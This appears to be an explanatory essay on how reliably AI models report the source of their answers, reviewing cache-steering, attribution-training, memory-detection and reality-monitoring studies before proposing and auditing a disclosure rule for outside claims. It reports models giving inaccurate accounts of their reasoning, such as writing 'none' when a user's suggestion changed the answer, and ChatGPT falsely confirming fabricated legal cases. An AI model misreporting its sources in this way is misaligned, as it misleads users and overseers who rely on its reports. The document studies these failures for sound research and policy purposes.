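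### Steering the source report and the answer

A transplant replaces a great many numbers at once, so it doesn't show which of them matter. Afendulev and colleagues calculated how the cached values differed on average between a supporting document and an irrelevant one. They then added this difference to the values for a finished question and answer, or subtracted it:

*new value = old value ± α × (average value after a supporting document − average value after an irrelevant one)*

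With α at 3, this reversed between 98.9% and 100% of source reports in the two smaller models, the only ones the researchers steered. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. But the natural size of the difference corresponds to an α of 1, where the method reversed between 0% and 43% of source reports, depending on the model and document. In a later test, the researchers edited the keys as well as the values and copied over only the component along the directions they had calculated, without amplifying the difference. This reversed 98% of source reports in one model and all of them in the other.

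They also steered the models earlier, while the models were still reading the question and writing the answer, and this changed the answers themselves. In one test, the models were told to rely on a false document but steered towards memory. OLMo switched to the remembered answer in 71% of cases and Qwen in 51%. Steering towards the document, against instructions to distrust it, worked in 85% of cases for OLMo and 73% for Qwen. Random changes had little effect, except that they pushed OLMo towards the document 24% of the time.

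This is probably the most encouraging result for source reports. If the same numbers influence both which source the model chooses and what it later says about it, the statement is at least connected to the process it describes. But the effect on answers was weaker, and this connection doesn't make the statement accurate.

### Available or used

Afendulev and colleagues calculated the 0% and 100% figures only from runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected source report before any editing, so the figures are not accuracy rates. Between 92% and 100% of runs qualified, except for the smaller OLMo model with irrelevant facts, where only about 81% did and most of the failures were refusals to answer. This selection makes sense in a study of what changes a source report, but it excludes the cases in which the model was already wrong before editing. The researchers also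 used only one wording of the question about the source, and users will ask in many ways.

The true facts raise a deeper problem, because the expected source report is "context" even though the model evidently could have answered without the document. The cached numbers may reflect only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two by keeping a false document and changing whether the instructions favoured the document or memory. The differences they measured this way could also alter source reports. But the model's answers had changed along with the instructions, and the researchers left open whether the numbers reflect availability or use.

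If the contract contains a four-year period, the reply "from the contract" may therefore mean little more than that the contract mentions it. This may not matter to the company, which can read the clause itself, unless it takes the reply as evidence that the system read the contract carefully.

A model can use its cached state to report where an answer came from only in the conversation that produced the answer. If someone pastes the answer into a new chat and asks where it came from, the model in that chat can use only the text.

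### A line that credits the source

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test of whether information mattered. They asked questions about trivia and common misconceptions and included a hesitant suggestion from the user about the answer. Their instructions resembled a disclosure rule. The model had to end with a line beginning "RELIED ON" that named any supplied information its answer depended on, or said "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge.

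They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. If the model had adopted the suggested answer but gave it at most once in those four attempts, the suggestion counted as influential. If the model gave that answer at least three times anyway, or had not adopted it in the first place, the suggestion did not count. They left out cases in between. The score was

*balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited)*

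A model scores 0.5 if it always credits the user or if it never does. Eleven leading commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Credited an influential suggestion (%) | Credited another suggestion (%) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 23 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 65 | 0.53 |
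| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 1 | 0.53 |

Most of the models usually wrote "none" even when a user's suggestion had changed their answer. Their rare admissions were not very informative either, because suggestions rarely changed an answer. For Claude Opus 5.5, they did so in 126 of at most about 3,400 cases. Crediting the user in 10% of those 126 cases gives about 13 correct admissions, while crediting the user in 2% of the rest gives perhaps 60 mistaken ones.

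Findings about a hesitant user's suggestions may not apply to documents such as contracts, since a model's training may discourage it from admitting that it deferred to a guess. With documents, a model can make the opposite error and credit a source that did not affect its answer. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, also used in the cache experiments, science questions with passages that argued for a wrong answer. The model tended to credit the passage even when it had made no difference. When they presented the suggested answer as a web search result, the model credited the search in 94% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, but also in 49% of the cases where it had not. This fits the suspicion that a model's report of its source partly reflects which sources were available, although Zhou and colleagues let the model reason before answering and the cache experiments did not.

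### Training a model to credit its sources

Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training each model on its own responses. They first corrected only the last line of each response, using the result of the test with the suggestion removed. On the main test, four open models scored between 0.49 and 0.80 before training and between 0.85 and 0.90 after it. On the science passages, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

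A suggestion's influence is easy to identify when the model's answer matches a wrong suggestion, because the model would rarely have given that answer otherwise. It is harder to identify when the model gives the suggested answer but might have known it anyway. The trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.82 on these harder cases, a real improvement that still leaves many errors.

Explaining the standard to the model didn't have the same effect. When the instructions told Qwen3-8B to name only information without which its answer would have changed, its score went from 0.49 to 0.51. Training it to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, which users did not see, also left the last line of its answer no better than chance. Training on users' suggestions alone lowered the model's score for crediting search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because it learned to credit the user or nobody. A developer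 would have to train on every kind of source that its product handles.

Under this test, if the contract repeats a four-year period that the system already knew, the correct last line is "none", because removing it doesn't change the answer. A company that reads "none" beside the deadline could easily conclude that the contract doesn't contain one. Zhou and colleagues also worry that users will treat "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge. They recommend using such statements alongside running the model again without the information.

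### Looking for memory in a model's internal values

A detector that reads the model's internal values would not depend on the model's own statement. Yu and colleagues built one in May 2026 for passages that might overlap with a model's training data. They ran the model once with a passage in its input and once without it, and compared the internal values at the last word. At each layer they reduced the difference to a single number:

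*shift = (internal values with the passage − internal values without it) · direction*

The dot means they measured how far the values had moved along one direction, which they had calculated from a sample of passages. A simple classifier then used the shifts at about ten to twenty layers to predict whether the passage had been in the training data.

They measured the classifier's success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random passage from the training data than to a random passage from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across nine models, the classifier's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95. Methods that used only the probability the model assigned to the text scored 0.55 to 0.60. Adding information about the model's written output barely improved the classifier, so almost all of the signal was internal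 to the model.

The classifier predicts whether the model saw a passage in training, which Yu and colleagues use as a stand-in for whether the model could answer from memory. Its AUC of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that it identifies the source of 95% of answers. Whether a passage was in the training data can easily be a poor guide to where the answer came from. The company's contract was presumably never in the training data, but New York's statute was, so the model can answer from its memory of the statute while the classifier correctly labels the contract unfamiliar. A model can also read a familiar statute and take the answer from the page. Yu and colleagues had no record of which source the model used in any single case, and they state that their method does not certify one.

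Even the labels for training data are uncertain. Yu and colleagues treated Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as part of the training data and passages from after February 2018 as outside it. But Song and colleagues list December 2023 as the data cutoff for Llama 3.1, one of the models in Yu and colleagues' study. Some of the passages treated as unseen may well have been in that model's training data, and the classifier could have been detecting differences between older and newer articles.

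Yu and colleagues matched passages by topic to rule out one such explanation, and the AUC fell by at most 0.06. They also got good results with books. But on another benchmark, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55. They attribute this to the two groups of passages coming from different collections of text, but that should normally make the groups easier to tell apart.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* describes a way to get more reliable labels for where an answer came from. The researchers first asked a model for a name, such as a person's or place's, without showing it the Wikipedia passage. They deleted the name from the passage if the model knew it, so that the model had to recall it, and left it in otherwise, so that the model had to read it. A probe of the model's internal values could then distinguish recall from reading with a score of up to 0.96 out of 1,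 and it also worked well on two other sets of questions.

Some of that success may come from the wording of the passages, because classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65. The larger limitation is that the model had only one source available each time. This makes the labels reliable, but the method is much less informative about cases where a contract and the model's memory agree.

Users of commercial systems can't normally see these internal values, so only the developer could run such a detector. It would probably be fast enough, since a prototype by Yu and colleagues took about a quarter of a second on average.

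### Asking later in the conversation

People who work with a long document may ask several questions before they wonder where an earlier answer came from. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, July 2026) tested how well models keep track of who supplied what. In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether a memory comes from perception or imagination.

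The researchers tested six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families with pairs of words. Sometimes the model received both words and had to copy the second, and sometimes it received only the first and had to make up the second. It then had to classify the second word as external or internal.

When the question came straight after the word, every model recognised all of its own words. Accuracy on supplied words varied, falling to 48% for the smallest model when the researchers spread the steps over several turns. Many of the errors occurred because the model had failed to copy the supplied word correctly.

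In a second experiment, the models worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources. Accuracy fell to 47.6% on their own words and was 66.4% on supplied words. Much of that gap may come from a tendency to answer "external". Without feedback on their replies, the models correctly identified the source of 76% of supplied words and 38% of their own, an average of 57%, which is not far above guessing. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was a clear exception and distinguished the two fairly well.

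Telling the models whether each reply was right removed the gap between the two kinds of words, but average accuracy stayed at about 57%. One Gemma model began to reverse its answers systematically. After the delay, the models' stated confidence did not predict whether a reply was correct.

The models' poor performance is surprising because they could in principle look back through the conversation. Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum input length at their software's default, so the longest conversations may have lost their opening turns. They also acknowledge that word pairs are much simpler than retrieved documents. A made-up word also differs from a remembered fact, and a contract clause is easier to find again than one word in a list. Still, the result suggests that a system that supplied "four years" from memory early in a conversation might later mistakenly attribute it to the user.

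### What a disclosure rule can assume

A rule can reasonably assume that a model's report of its source is somewhat informative when the model gives it with the answer and the document either plainly states the fact or is unrelated to it. A rule that requires disclosure should therefore require it in the answer itself, not only when a user asks later. It would be unwise to assume much more about commercial systems, because the experiments with documents used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the larger commercial models did poorly when Zhou and colleagues tested them on users' suggestions.

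The rule cannot depend on anyone being able to verify a model's report of its source when the document and the model's memory agree. Afendulev and colleagues could not tell whether the model had used a document or only had it available, even though they could edit every number in the cache, and the detectors either lack labels for this case or leave it out. The company can still check the clause itself in this case.

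Disclosure matters most for claims that the contract does not support. For these, the company learns very little from "I answered from memory", even if it is true. Like Ohio Bell, the company needs to know what the figure is based on, which here means the name of the law.

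## A disclosure rule for AI answers from documents

The argument for making AI systems disclose outside claims starts from what disclosure does in court. It has four premises:

1. People cannot challenge a fact from outside the record if they don't know that somebody added it.
2. Disclosure gives them a way to challenge it.
3. Somebody is able and willing to do so.
4. The mistakes this prevents are worth the trouble of disclosing.

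Ohio Bell's case fits all four. The company had the experts and the motive to challenge the commission's figures, and the commission only had to copy its price lists into its findings.

The premises are less secure for a company that uploads a contract and asks how long it has to sue.

### Where the comparison with courts is weak

Courts distrust outside facts partly because the parties are entitled to choose their own evidence, and a judge who adds to it usually helps one of them. An AI system that adds a four-year deadline to its answer isn't unfair to anyone in this way. The company wanted an answer and never asked the system to use only the contract. It also has the contract and could look for the deadline there.

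This is a good argument against forbidding outside claims, but the company can want the deadline and still want to know that the contract doesn't contain it. Having the contract doesn't help much, because people often use these systems to avoid reading the documents, and a user who hasn't read the contract won't notice that the deadline isn't in it. *After the latest NotebookLM update, I'm rethinking how much I trust AI* (Sood, 2026), a review of Google's document assistant, has a section headed "Finally, someone read all 87 pages for me".

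The second premise has a different problem, because an AI answer cannot be appealed. In court, the judge has to rule on an objection, and a higher court can reverse the ruling. A user who objects to an AI answer usually gets another answer from the same system. Zhang's 2026 student note, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes an example from the 2023 federal case *Mata v. Avianca*. The lawyers had filed a brief citing six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers insisted that they had been diligent because they had asked ChatGPT to verify the cases. ChatGPT had falsely answered that the cases were in Westlaw and LexisNexis.

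Still, a user needs an appeal less than a litigant does. Ohio Bell had to pay the refunds unless a higher court stopped the order, whereas a company can disregard an AI answer it doesn't believe. But the company needs a way to check the answer without relying on the system that gave it. A notice that a claim is not from the contract would not provide this, so a rule for AI should also require the system to cite a source for the claim.

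The lack of an opponent is a more serious problem. Linna and Linna (2025) write in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that every step of a legal decision must be "justifiable and controllable", so that the parties, appeal courts and the public can scrutinise it. An AI answer often has only one reader, who may be pleased with it. For example, a company that hopes it still has time to sue won't search very hard for evidence that the deadline has passed.

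An opponent may turn up later. If the company sues in the fourth year, the seller's lawyers will look for a shorter period. If they find one in an annex, the company will have lost both its claim and the legal fees it paid to pursue it. A label next to the deadline would have given the company a reason to look for a shorter period while there was still time to sue. Readers also have some motive to check a labelled claim, because they bear the loss if it is wrong, and they can pass it to someone who knows the subject. None of this does much for people who have nobody to ask, and official notice has the same weakness.

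### Whether readers would act on a label

The fourth premise fails if everyone ignores the labels. In a poll that accompanied Sood's review, 69% of 365 readers chose "I trust it but always double-check the facts", 19% were still sceptical of anything AI told them, and 7% trusted it fully. But readers chose whether to vote and described their own habits, so the poll does not show how many ever open a citation. Double-checking can also mean very little, as it did for the lawyers in *Mata*. The review's subtitle is "My trust issues caught me trusting AI", although Sood had grown increasingly sceptical of AI over the years.

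Sood also observes that every chatbot shows users some version of the warning that AI can make mistakes. This warning applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help the reader decide which ones to check first. A label on a specific sentence gives the reader a reason to check that sentence before others, provided that labels are fairly rare.

The legal tests by Das and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how rare disclosures would be. GPT-5's answers about the GDPR made about 18 claims each, and with one search method about one claim in seven went beyond the retrieved passages. If the system labelled all of these, an answer would have two or three labels. That seems tolerable, but an answer that explained more of the law's background could easily have ten. A workable rule therefore has to exempt claims that don't matter.

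An ignored label costs very little, so most readers could ignore labels and the rule might still be worthwhile. If one company in fifty looks up the deadline and saves a claim worth $100,000, the average benefit is $2,000 for a sentence that takes a few seconds to read. (Most outside claims matter far less than this one.)

But labels can do harm, because readers who learn that a system labels its additions will probably trust the unlabelled sentences more. An outside claim that the system fails to label is then more dangerous than it would be if the system labelled nothing.

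### Leaving the model's reasons aside

Rule 201 tests whether a fact is well enough established to accept without evidence. Nobody has to work out why the judge believes it.

A rule for AI could work the same way. The system would have to disclose every outside claim, meaning any claim the documents don't support, wherever it came from. Claims the documents support would need no disclosure, even if the model produced them from memory.

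This avoids most of the difficulties of tracing an answer to its source. A checker doesn't need access to the model's internal values, and the rule doesn't depend on source reports. Two people with the same contract and the same answer should usually reach the same verdict. Developers can already buy an automated version of the check. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that scores from 0 to 1 how far an answer agrees with a set of supplied texts and cites the texts that support each claim. The service does not count a claim as grounded if the texts only partly support it.

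The label also becomes easier to word. It can read "Your contract does not contain this deadline," which the company can verify by searching the file, whereas "This came from training data" describes a computation that the company can't see.

But a rule about support misses some things that a rule about use would cover. Suppose the company asks about twenty contracts, and nineteen of them repeat the statutory four years. A system that ignored all of them and answered from memory would be right nineteen times, and could cite a clause each time. The rule would require no labels for those answers, and the company might conclude that the system reads contracts well. The twentieth contract says one year, but the system still answers "four years". That answer is unsupported, so it breaks the rule if it has no label. The rule therefore covers the answer that causes harm, but somebody has to check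 the contract to find the violation, because a system that ignored the contract is unlikely to label its answer correctly.

The same is true of a misread clause, where the claim needs a label but the system will probably attach a citation instead.

Outside knowledge can also shape what an answer leaves out. A system might omit a clause from a summary because the model learned in training that courts rarely enforce such clauses. Every sentence in the summary could be fully supported, and the company would still miss a clause it might have wanted to argue about. A disclosure rule based on support cannot cover this omission, and a rule based on use would cover it only if somebody could detect the influence.

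Germany and Japan ban judges from using private knowledge, but nobody can confirm that a judge has obeyed. It is slightly easier to check whether a language model has used outside knowledge, because researchers can change the documents and run it again, but a company with one contract and one answer can't be expected to do that. For a rule that ordinary users have to rely on, it seems better to ask whether the documents support the answer than whether the model used outside knowledge.

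### Seven clauses

A draft could read as follows:

1. Scope. The rule applies when a system presents an answer as resting on supplied documents. Only the text that the model received counts, not everything in the user's files.
2. Background knowledge. The system need not label the ordinary understanding of words and the world that readers need to follow the documents.
3. Materiality. The system must label any other outside claim if a sensible user might act differently on learning that it was false. This extends to background knowledge once the user questions it.
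4. Label. The system places the label next to the claim and tells the user that the documents do not establish it.
5. Source. The system names something the user can check, such as a statute, and the place and date it has assumed. If it can't, it admits this.
6. Documents-only answers. A user can ask for an answer without outside claims. The system then lists what the documents leave open.
7. Log. The system stores the question, the passages the model received, the answer, the labels, the claims it exempted and the version of the model.

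The second sentence of the scope clause deals with a problem that the developer Roy_Naquin met while building a research assistant on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Investigating undocumented File Search retrieval limits* describes how Roy_Naquin uploaded more than fifteen papers and asked how the work of four authors was related. The answer had four citation markers, but only two led to passages that the search had returned. Roy_Naquin concluded that the rest came from the model's training.

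The draft treats claims like those about the missing papers as outside claims, because the model had not received the papers and the user who clicked on the marker found nothing. One could argue that the claims had support, since the papers were in the collection. Often it would be best for the system to search again and add a label only if that fails.

Google's grounding software has something like the background exemption. Software documentation on HexDocs describes a field that records whether a claim required a check. If the system classifies a claim as not needing one, it skips the check and returns no score or source. A developer has to trust this classification unless the software keeps a list of the exempted claims, so the draft includes them in the log.

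The materiality clause is harder to apply because users often don't say what they plan to do with an answer. Someone who asks for a deadline will probably rely on it, but someone who asks for a summary might want it for almost anything. An unnecessary label wastes only a few words, so a system should probably add one when it is unclear whether a number, a date or a legal right is material.

Courts have no real equivalent of the documents-only answer. Linna and Linna point out that a judge must deliver a judgment and cannot declare the matter unclear. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the judge needs a way to fill the gap or a rule about which side loses. An AI system can stop at "the contract does not set a deadline", which may be exactly what a lawyer drafting a complaint from the contract wants.

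The log serves the same purpose as the record on appeal, but keeping it conflicts with customers' wish to have their data deleted. Adobe (2024) told business customers that its cloud services automatically deleted uploaded documents, prompts and answers after 12 hours, except for the saved chat history and anything that users reported. A company with confidential contracts would consider this a benefit. The rule could allow for this by letting the customer, rather than the software company, keep the log. But then an employee who used the employer's system would have to ask the employer for the log.

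### A question about parental leave

Suppose an employee in the United States uploads her employer's leave policy, which gives employees eight weeks of paid parental leave and requires written notice at least 30 days before the leave starts. She plans to start on March 10, 2027, and asks how much leave she can take and what she has to do. The answer contains four claims.

| Claim | Basis | What the draft rule requires |
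|---|---|---|
| She can take eight weeks of paid leave | The policy states it | No label |
| She must give notice by February 8 | A calculation from the policy's 30 days and her start date | No label, but the answer should show the calculation |
| An email counts as written notice | Background knowledge | No label unless she questions it |
| Federal law also gives her 12 weeks of unpaid leave | The model's memory | A label and a source |

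The notice date follows from the policy and the calendar, although the policy doesn't state it. February has 28 days in 2027; in a leap year, the date would be February 9. The calculation also uses the start date she gave in her question. A system can safely accept that date because she knows when she wants to stop working. It should not accept an assumption about the policy or the law in the same way. Many of the legal AI systems that Das and colleagues tested accepted such assumptions.

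A calculation needs a label if one of its inputs comes from outside the document. The company's deadline of March 2027 is an example, because the four years used to calculate it aren't in the contract.

In most offices, nobody would notice the claim about email, but it is still a claim about how this employer will read its own policy, and another page of the handbook might require a form. If she asks whether an email is enough, the exemption no longer applies, and the system should answer that the policy doesn't specify.

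The claim about federal law is roughly right but quite misleading. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave for a new child. But an employee is eligible only after 12 months with the employer and 1,250 hours of work in the past year, and the employer must have at least 50 employees within 75 miles of her workplace. The employer can normally count the paid weeks towards the 12. An employee who reads that the law "also" gives her 12 weeks might tell her manager that she will be away for 20, when she may be entitled to 12 in total.

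She would not discover this mistake from a label that showed only that the claim was not in the policy. If the label also names the Act, she can find the conditions in a few minutes or ask the human resources department a precise question. A good answer, only slightly longer than the original, would be that the policy does not mention unpaid leave, that she may get up to 12 weeks in total under the Family and Medical Leave Act, and that some states have their own schemes.

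If she had asked for a documents-only answer, she would have learned that she has eight paid weeks and that the policy doesn't address further leave. This is accurate, but an employee who has never heard of the Act might conclude that she can take only eight weeks. The system should therefore make clear that other rules may apply, even when it leaves them out.

### How products handle outside knowledge

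Current products mostly handle outside knowledge through a conversation-wide setting or by leaving some sentences uncited, and the draft rule would require more than either.

Google originally chose exclusion for its document assistant, NotebookLM. Google's *Frequently asked questions* says the assistant "won't provide a response" if the answer isn't in the source material. Under that rule, the employee would have learned nothing about federal law. Google renamed the product Gemini Notebook in July 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*). On its current help page, Google still promises answers based only on the user's sources, but it also describes newer, experimental functions that can search the web and work "with or without sources". So the promise no longer covers everything a user can do in the chat.

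An unofficial copy of the assistant's instructions, in Mintlify's *NotebookLM Chat*, closely resembles the draft's label clause. If any part of an answer comes from outside the sources, the model must make this clear and add that the user may want to verify it independently. It does not have to name a source. The copy may not be genuine or current, so it is weak evidence of how the product works. If it is genuine, Google publicly promised that the assistant would exclude outside information while preparing for the model to add some anyway, which would have been sensible given how often models do.

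Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants, has a setting called general knowledge that lets the builder decide whether an assistant may use outside knowledge. According to a Microsoft support page, when the setting is on, the assistant uses both the supplied documents and the model's training, and relies on the model if the documents lack an answer. Microsoft's training page *Add knowledge to an agent* advises builders to turn the setting off if answers should rest only on the information they supplied.

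This gives the builder a choice that the draft would give to the user. An employee who asks a company assistant about leave may not know which setting the builder chose. The setting may also fail. Another Microsoft support page covers cases in which it "may not be functioning as intended" and the assistant uses general knowledge despite the restriction. Zhang is more confident and argues that an instruction to use only the retrieved excerpts forces the model to tie every sentence to evidence or respond that it doesn't know, which creates a "functional audit trail". The experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Das and colleagues contradict this. An instruction makes outside claims less common, but somebody still has to check the answers.

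In 2024 Adobe treated the absence of a citation as the label for an answer from outside the document. It explained that its Acrobat assistant looked only at the document, but that a model could answer a question like "What is the capital of France?" from its training. A "lack of attributions or added qualifiers" would indicate such an answer.

That is an unreliable signal because a citation can be missing for other reasons. Google says its assistant may refer to a short source as a whole without citing any particular text. Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes several other reasons. Claude cannot cite a scanned page without extractable text, or the title and background notes that a developer attaches to a document, although it receives those notes. It may also produce few or no citations if the developer asks for an answer in a strict data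 format. The employee's policy could easily be a scan, and then a correct answer of eight weeks would have no citation either.

Abbas and colleagues found that citations also appear where they shouldn't. A reader who assumed that uncited sentences came from the model's memory and cited ones from the document would often be wrong about both.

Adobe's *Use the AI Assistant*, updated in September 2026, describes a clearer approach now used in another part of Acrobat. Users choose one source at a time from their own document collections, the web and "AI Knowledge" (the model's built-in knowledge). If the employee selects AI Knowledge and asks about federal leave, she knows the answer doesn't come from her policy.

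The separation probably works well for questions that need only one source. Her original question needed two, so she would have to know to ask it twice and then combine the answers herself. The earlier conversation also remains available to the assistant when a user switches, so a statement from AI Knowledge could reappear in a later answer about the collection. Even when the user chooses the collection, the model may still add material from memory.

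Developers could implement much of the draft rule with existing tools. With Anthropic's citations feature, Claude returns its answer in blocks, each with any supporting citations, so a program can pick out the blocks that have none. A support check could then exclude the blocks that the documents do establish, and the system could label the rest. The sources for those labeled blocks would have to come from another tool or process, because Anthropic designed the feature to cite only the supplied documents. It could cite the leave policy but not the Family and Medical Leave Act.

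When a court uses such a system, the law on fair procedure may already require disclosure. Ishihara and colleagues report that judges in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany may use expert knowledge they acquired privately only under certain conditions, including that the knowledge is common among the relevant experts and that the judge discloses it to both parties and lets them comment. A judge who takes a medical fact from an AI answer would presumably have to meet the same conditions. But these duties apply only to the court, so they don't help an employee with a question about leave.

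### Searching the training data for a source

A model can often state a fact without being able to say reliably where it learned it. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, tried to get around this by searching the text on which a model had trained. They used Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters whose training data anyone can download. Their system, called RETAIN, answers a question in four steps:

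1. It searches an index of the training data for the ten passages closest in meaning to the question.
2. A version of the same model, which the researchers trained for this task, judges whether each passage contains enough information to answer.
3. If none does, the system replies "I don't know".
4. Otherwise it gives the first suitable passage to another trained version of the model, which writes the answer.

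The researchers tested this on trivia questions. For about 10,700 of them, they had found the answer in the training data, and for about 600 they had not. They scored each method with a combined measure:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Precision is the share of the system's answers that were correct, and recall is the share of answerable questions that it got right. RETAIN had a precision of 62.8% and a recall of 54.9%, for an F1 of 58.6. The same model had an F1 of 30.8 with a simple instruction to say so when it couldn't answer, and the best competing method had an F1 of 40.1. RETAIN also declined to answer 88% of a separate set of questions that nobody can answer.

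The passage is the useful part for a disclosure rule. If a four-year deadline comes from the model's training, a search of the training data might find the New York statute, which the system could show to the company. The training data may often contain a relevant passage. Kusuma and colleagues examined an older method that classed a question as outside a model's knowledge if the model did not always answer it correctly. The training data contained the answers to 94.7% of the questions it classed this way.

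Kusuma and colleagues' method shows which passage the software gave the model before it answered, although they write that it shows which training documents influence an answer. The model may have learned the fact from many other pages, or only from pages the search didn't find. This doesn't matter under a rule about support, because the company only needs a text that establishes the deadline.

The quality of the text matters. More than a third of RETAIN's answers did not match an accepted one, even though the system had judged the passage sufficient in each case. Training data also include outdated pages and confidently stated errors, and a passage about California would not help with a contract under New York law. Finding a claim in the training data shows only that someone wrote it down, and courts expect more than that from a source.

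Kusuma and colleagues found one reason to prefer training data to outside documents. When they gave the system a passage known to be relevant, it scored 68.3 with passages from the training data and 60.6 with documents from a trivia dataset. They suggest that a model makes better use of text it has seen before. But they chose the training passages by using another model to confirm that each one contained the answer, whereas the trivia dataset came with documents that had been matched to questions automatically, so some of those may not have contained the answer.

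Access to training data is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Outsiders can't search training data that a company keeps private, and the company may not want to show users passages from it, especially if other people own the copyright. Building the index for searching by meaning took 240 hours on three graphics processors, or 720 processor-hours. If the work grows in proportion to the text, a training set a hundred times larger would need about 72,000 processor-hours, which a large AI company could afford.

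For the four-year deadline and the parental leave, a simpler option is for the system to search the current statutes after drafting its answer and attach the provision it finds. This also catches changes in the law since the model's training, which a search of the training data would miss. Searching the training data would be more useful for claims that have no official source, such as how long a type of machine usually lasts. For those claims, the alternative may be to label the claim as unsourced.

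## How to test whether a system obeys the rule

An outside auditor could test whether a system obeys the draft rule by submitting documents and questions, reading the answers, and checking the log to see what text the model received. Writing the documents is the surest way to know what they support, so the auditor could take an ordinary purchase contract under New York law and prepare several versions that differ in one clause.

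### Versions of one contract

First, the auditor asks the system how long a buyer in New York has to sue over defective goods, without giving it a contract. If it reliably answers "four years", it can state the fact from memory. Li and colleagues used the same kind of baseline. The auditor then repeats the question with a contract that sets no deadline, one that sets a one-year deadline, and one that states the same four years. The auditor also gives the system a contract containing an invented fact that no model could have learned, such as a 17-day limit for reporting a defect, and asks about that fact instead.

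| What the contract contains | Answer | Does the answer need a label? | Can the auditor tell which source the model used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented limit of 17 days | 17 days | No | Yes, almost certainly the contract |
| No deadline for suing | Four years | Yes, and it should name the statute | Yes, something other than the contract |
| A deadline of one year | One year | No | Probably the contract |
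| A deadline of one year | Four years | Yes | Probably memory |
| A deadline of four years | Four years | No | No |

The auditor wrote the contracts, so they can be certain of the third column in every row. If the system reads the one-year contract and answers that the contract sets a one-year period but the law normally allows four years, only the four-year figure needs a label.

The last row shows why nobody can tell from the text alone whether a system obeys a rule about use. One system could take the four years from the clause while another recalls the statute, and the rule would require a label only from the second. If their answers are identical, the auditor has to give them the same mark, so one of the marks must be wrong. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the two systems could write identical answers about every contract that agrees with their memory. The internal signal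 that Yu and colleagues found doesn't help an outside auditor either, because the auditor can't see it.

Under a rule about support, both answers are correct without a label.

The four-year contract also helps identify systems that label by subject. A system that labels every legal deadline would get full marks on the contract without a deadline, but it would also wrongly label a deadline that the contract states. The auditor should therefore compare a system's answers across versions, much as Khan and Bhuyan compared each result with a control that lacked the planted words.

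Among contracts that don't state the deadline, those that discuss the subject without settling the point make a better test than those about something else. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes a check of 250 scientific claims paired with evidence that might not settle them. Two annotators, who could not see the existing labels, chose the same main label for 94.4% of the pairs. But when both thought the evidence was insufficient, they agreed on exactly how it fell short only 54.9% of the time. The disclosure rule requires only the first kind of judgment, on which the annotators agreed more often.

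The deadline still needs a label even if the contract has a clause choosing New York law. An auditor might worry that this clause partly addresses the deadline, but the deadline also depends on the statute, which is outside the contract.

### Counting the labels

Three numbers describe how well a system labels its claims:

*recall = outside claims that the system labelled ÷ all outside claims*

*false-alarm rate = supported claims that the system labelled ÷ all supported claims*

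*precision = outside claims that the system labelled ÷ all claims that it labelled*

Suppose the auditor collects 200 outside claims and 200 supported claims from a system's answers. The system labelled 150 of the outside claims, so its recall is 75%. It also labelled 20 of the supported claims, which is a false-alarm rate of 10%. With only 200 outside claims, the recall figure has a margin of error:

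*1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.06*

The system's true recall is therefore probably between 69% and 81%.

This formula assumes the claims are independent, but claims in the same answer often succeed or fail together. If the 200 outside claims came from 50 answers with four claims each, and claims in the same answer had a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be about 8 points. Khan and Bhuyan handled this by resampling whole questions instead of single claims. They drew a new set of questions from their data 2,000 times, recalculated the result each time, and reported the range of the middle 95% of results.

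Precision in this test is 150 ÷ 170, or 88%, which sounds excellent. But half of the claims in the test were outside claims, and in ordinary use the share may be much lower. If it is 5%, then 10,000 claims include 500 outside claims, of which the system labels 375. They also include 9,500 supported claims, of which it labels 950. Precision is then

*375 ÷ (375 + 950) ≈ 28%*

so about seven labels in ten are wrong, although the system is exactly as good as it was in the test.

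A user who checks these labels will usually find the claim in the contract, and will probably soon stop checking. If an answer makes 18 claims, as GPT-5's answers about the GDPR did on average, it will have two or three labels, and on average fewer than one of them will be correct. The unlabelled claims are more reliable, because only 1.4% of them are outside claims, compared with 5% of all claims. But the system still misses a quarter of the outside claims, and the deadline could be one of them.

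The 5% share of outside claims is only an assumption. If one claim in seven is an outside claim, as in one of the legal tests by Das and colleagues, a little over half of the labels would be correct. The auditor should estimate the share from a sample of real answers and report precision for that share, not for the share in the test.

If 5% of claims come from outside the documents, a system with 75% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 1% for four in five of its labels to be correct. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a point takes about 1,500 supported claims, so the auditor should collect far more supported claims than outside ones. This takes little work when the auditor writes the documents, because one contract with many clauses can supply dozens of supported claims.

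### When readers disagree

The auditor knows the right label for the deadline, but an answer will usually contain other claims that nobody planned for. Somebody has to decide whether the contract supports each of those claims.

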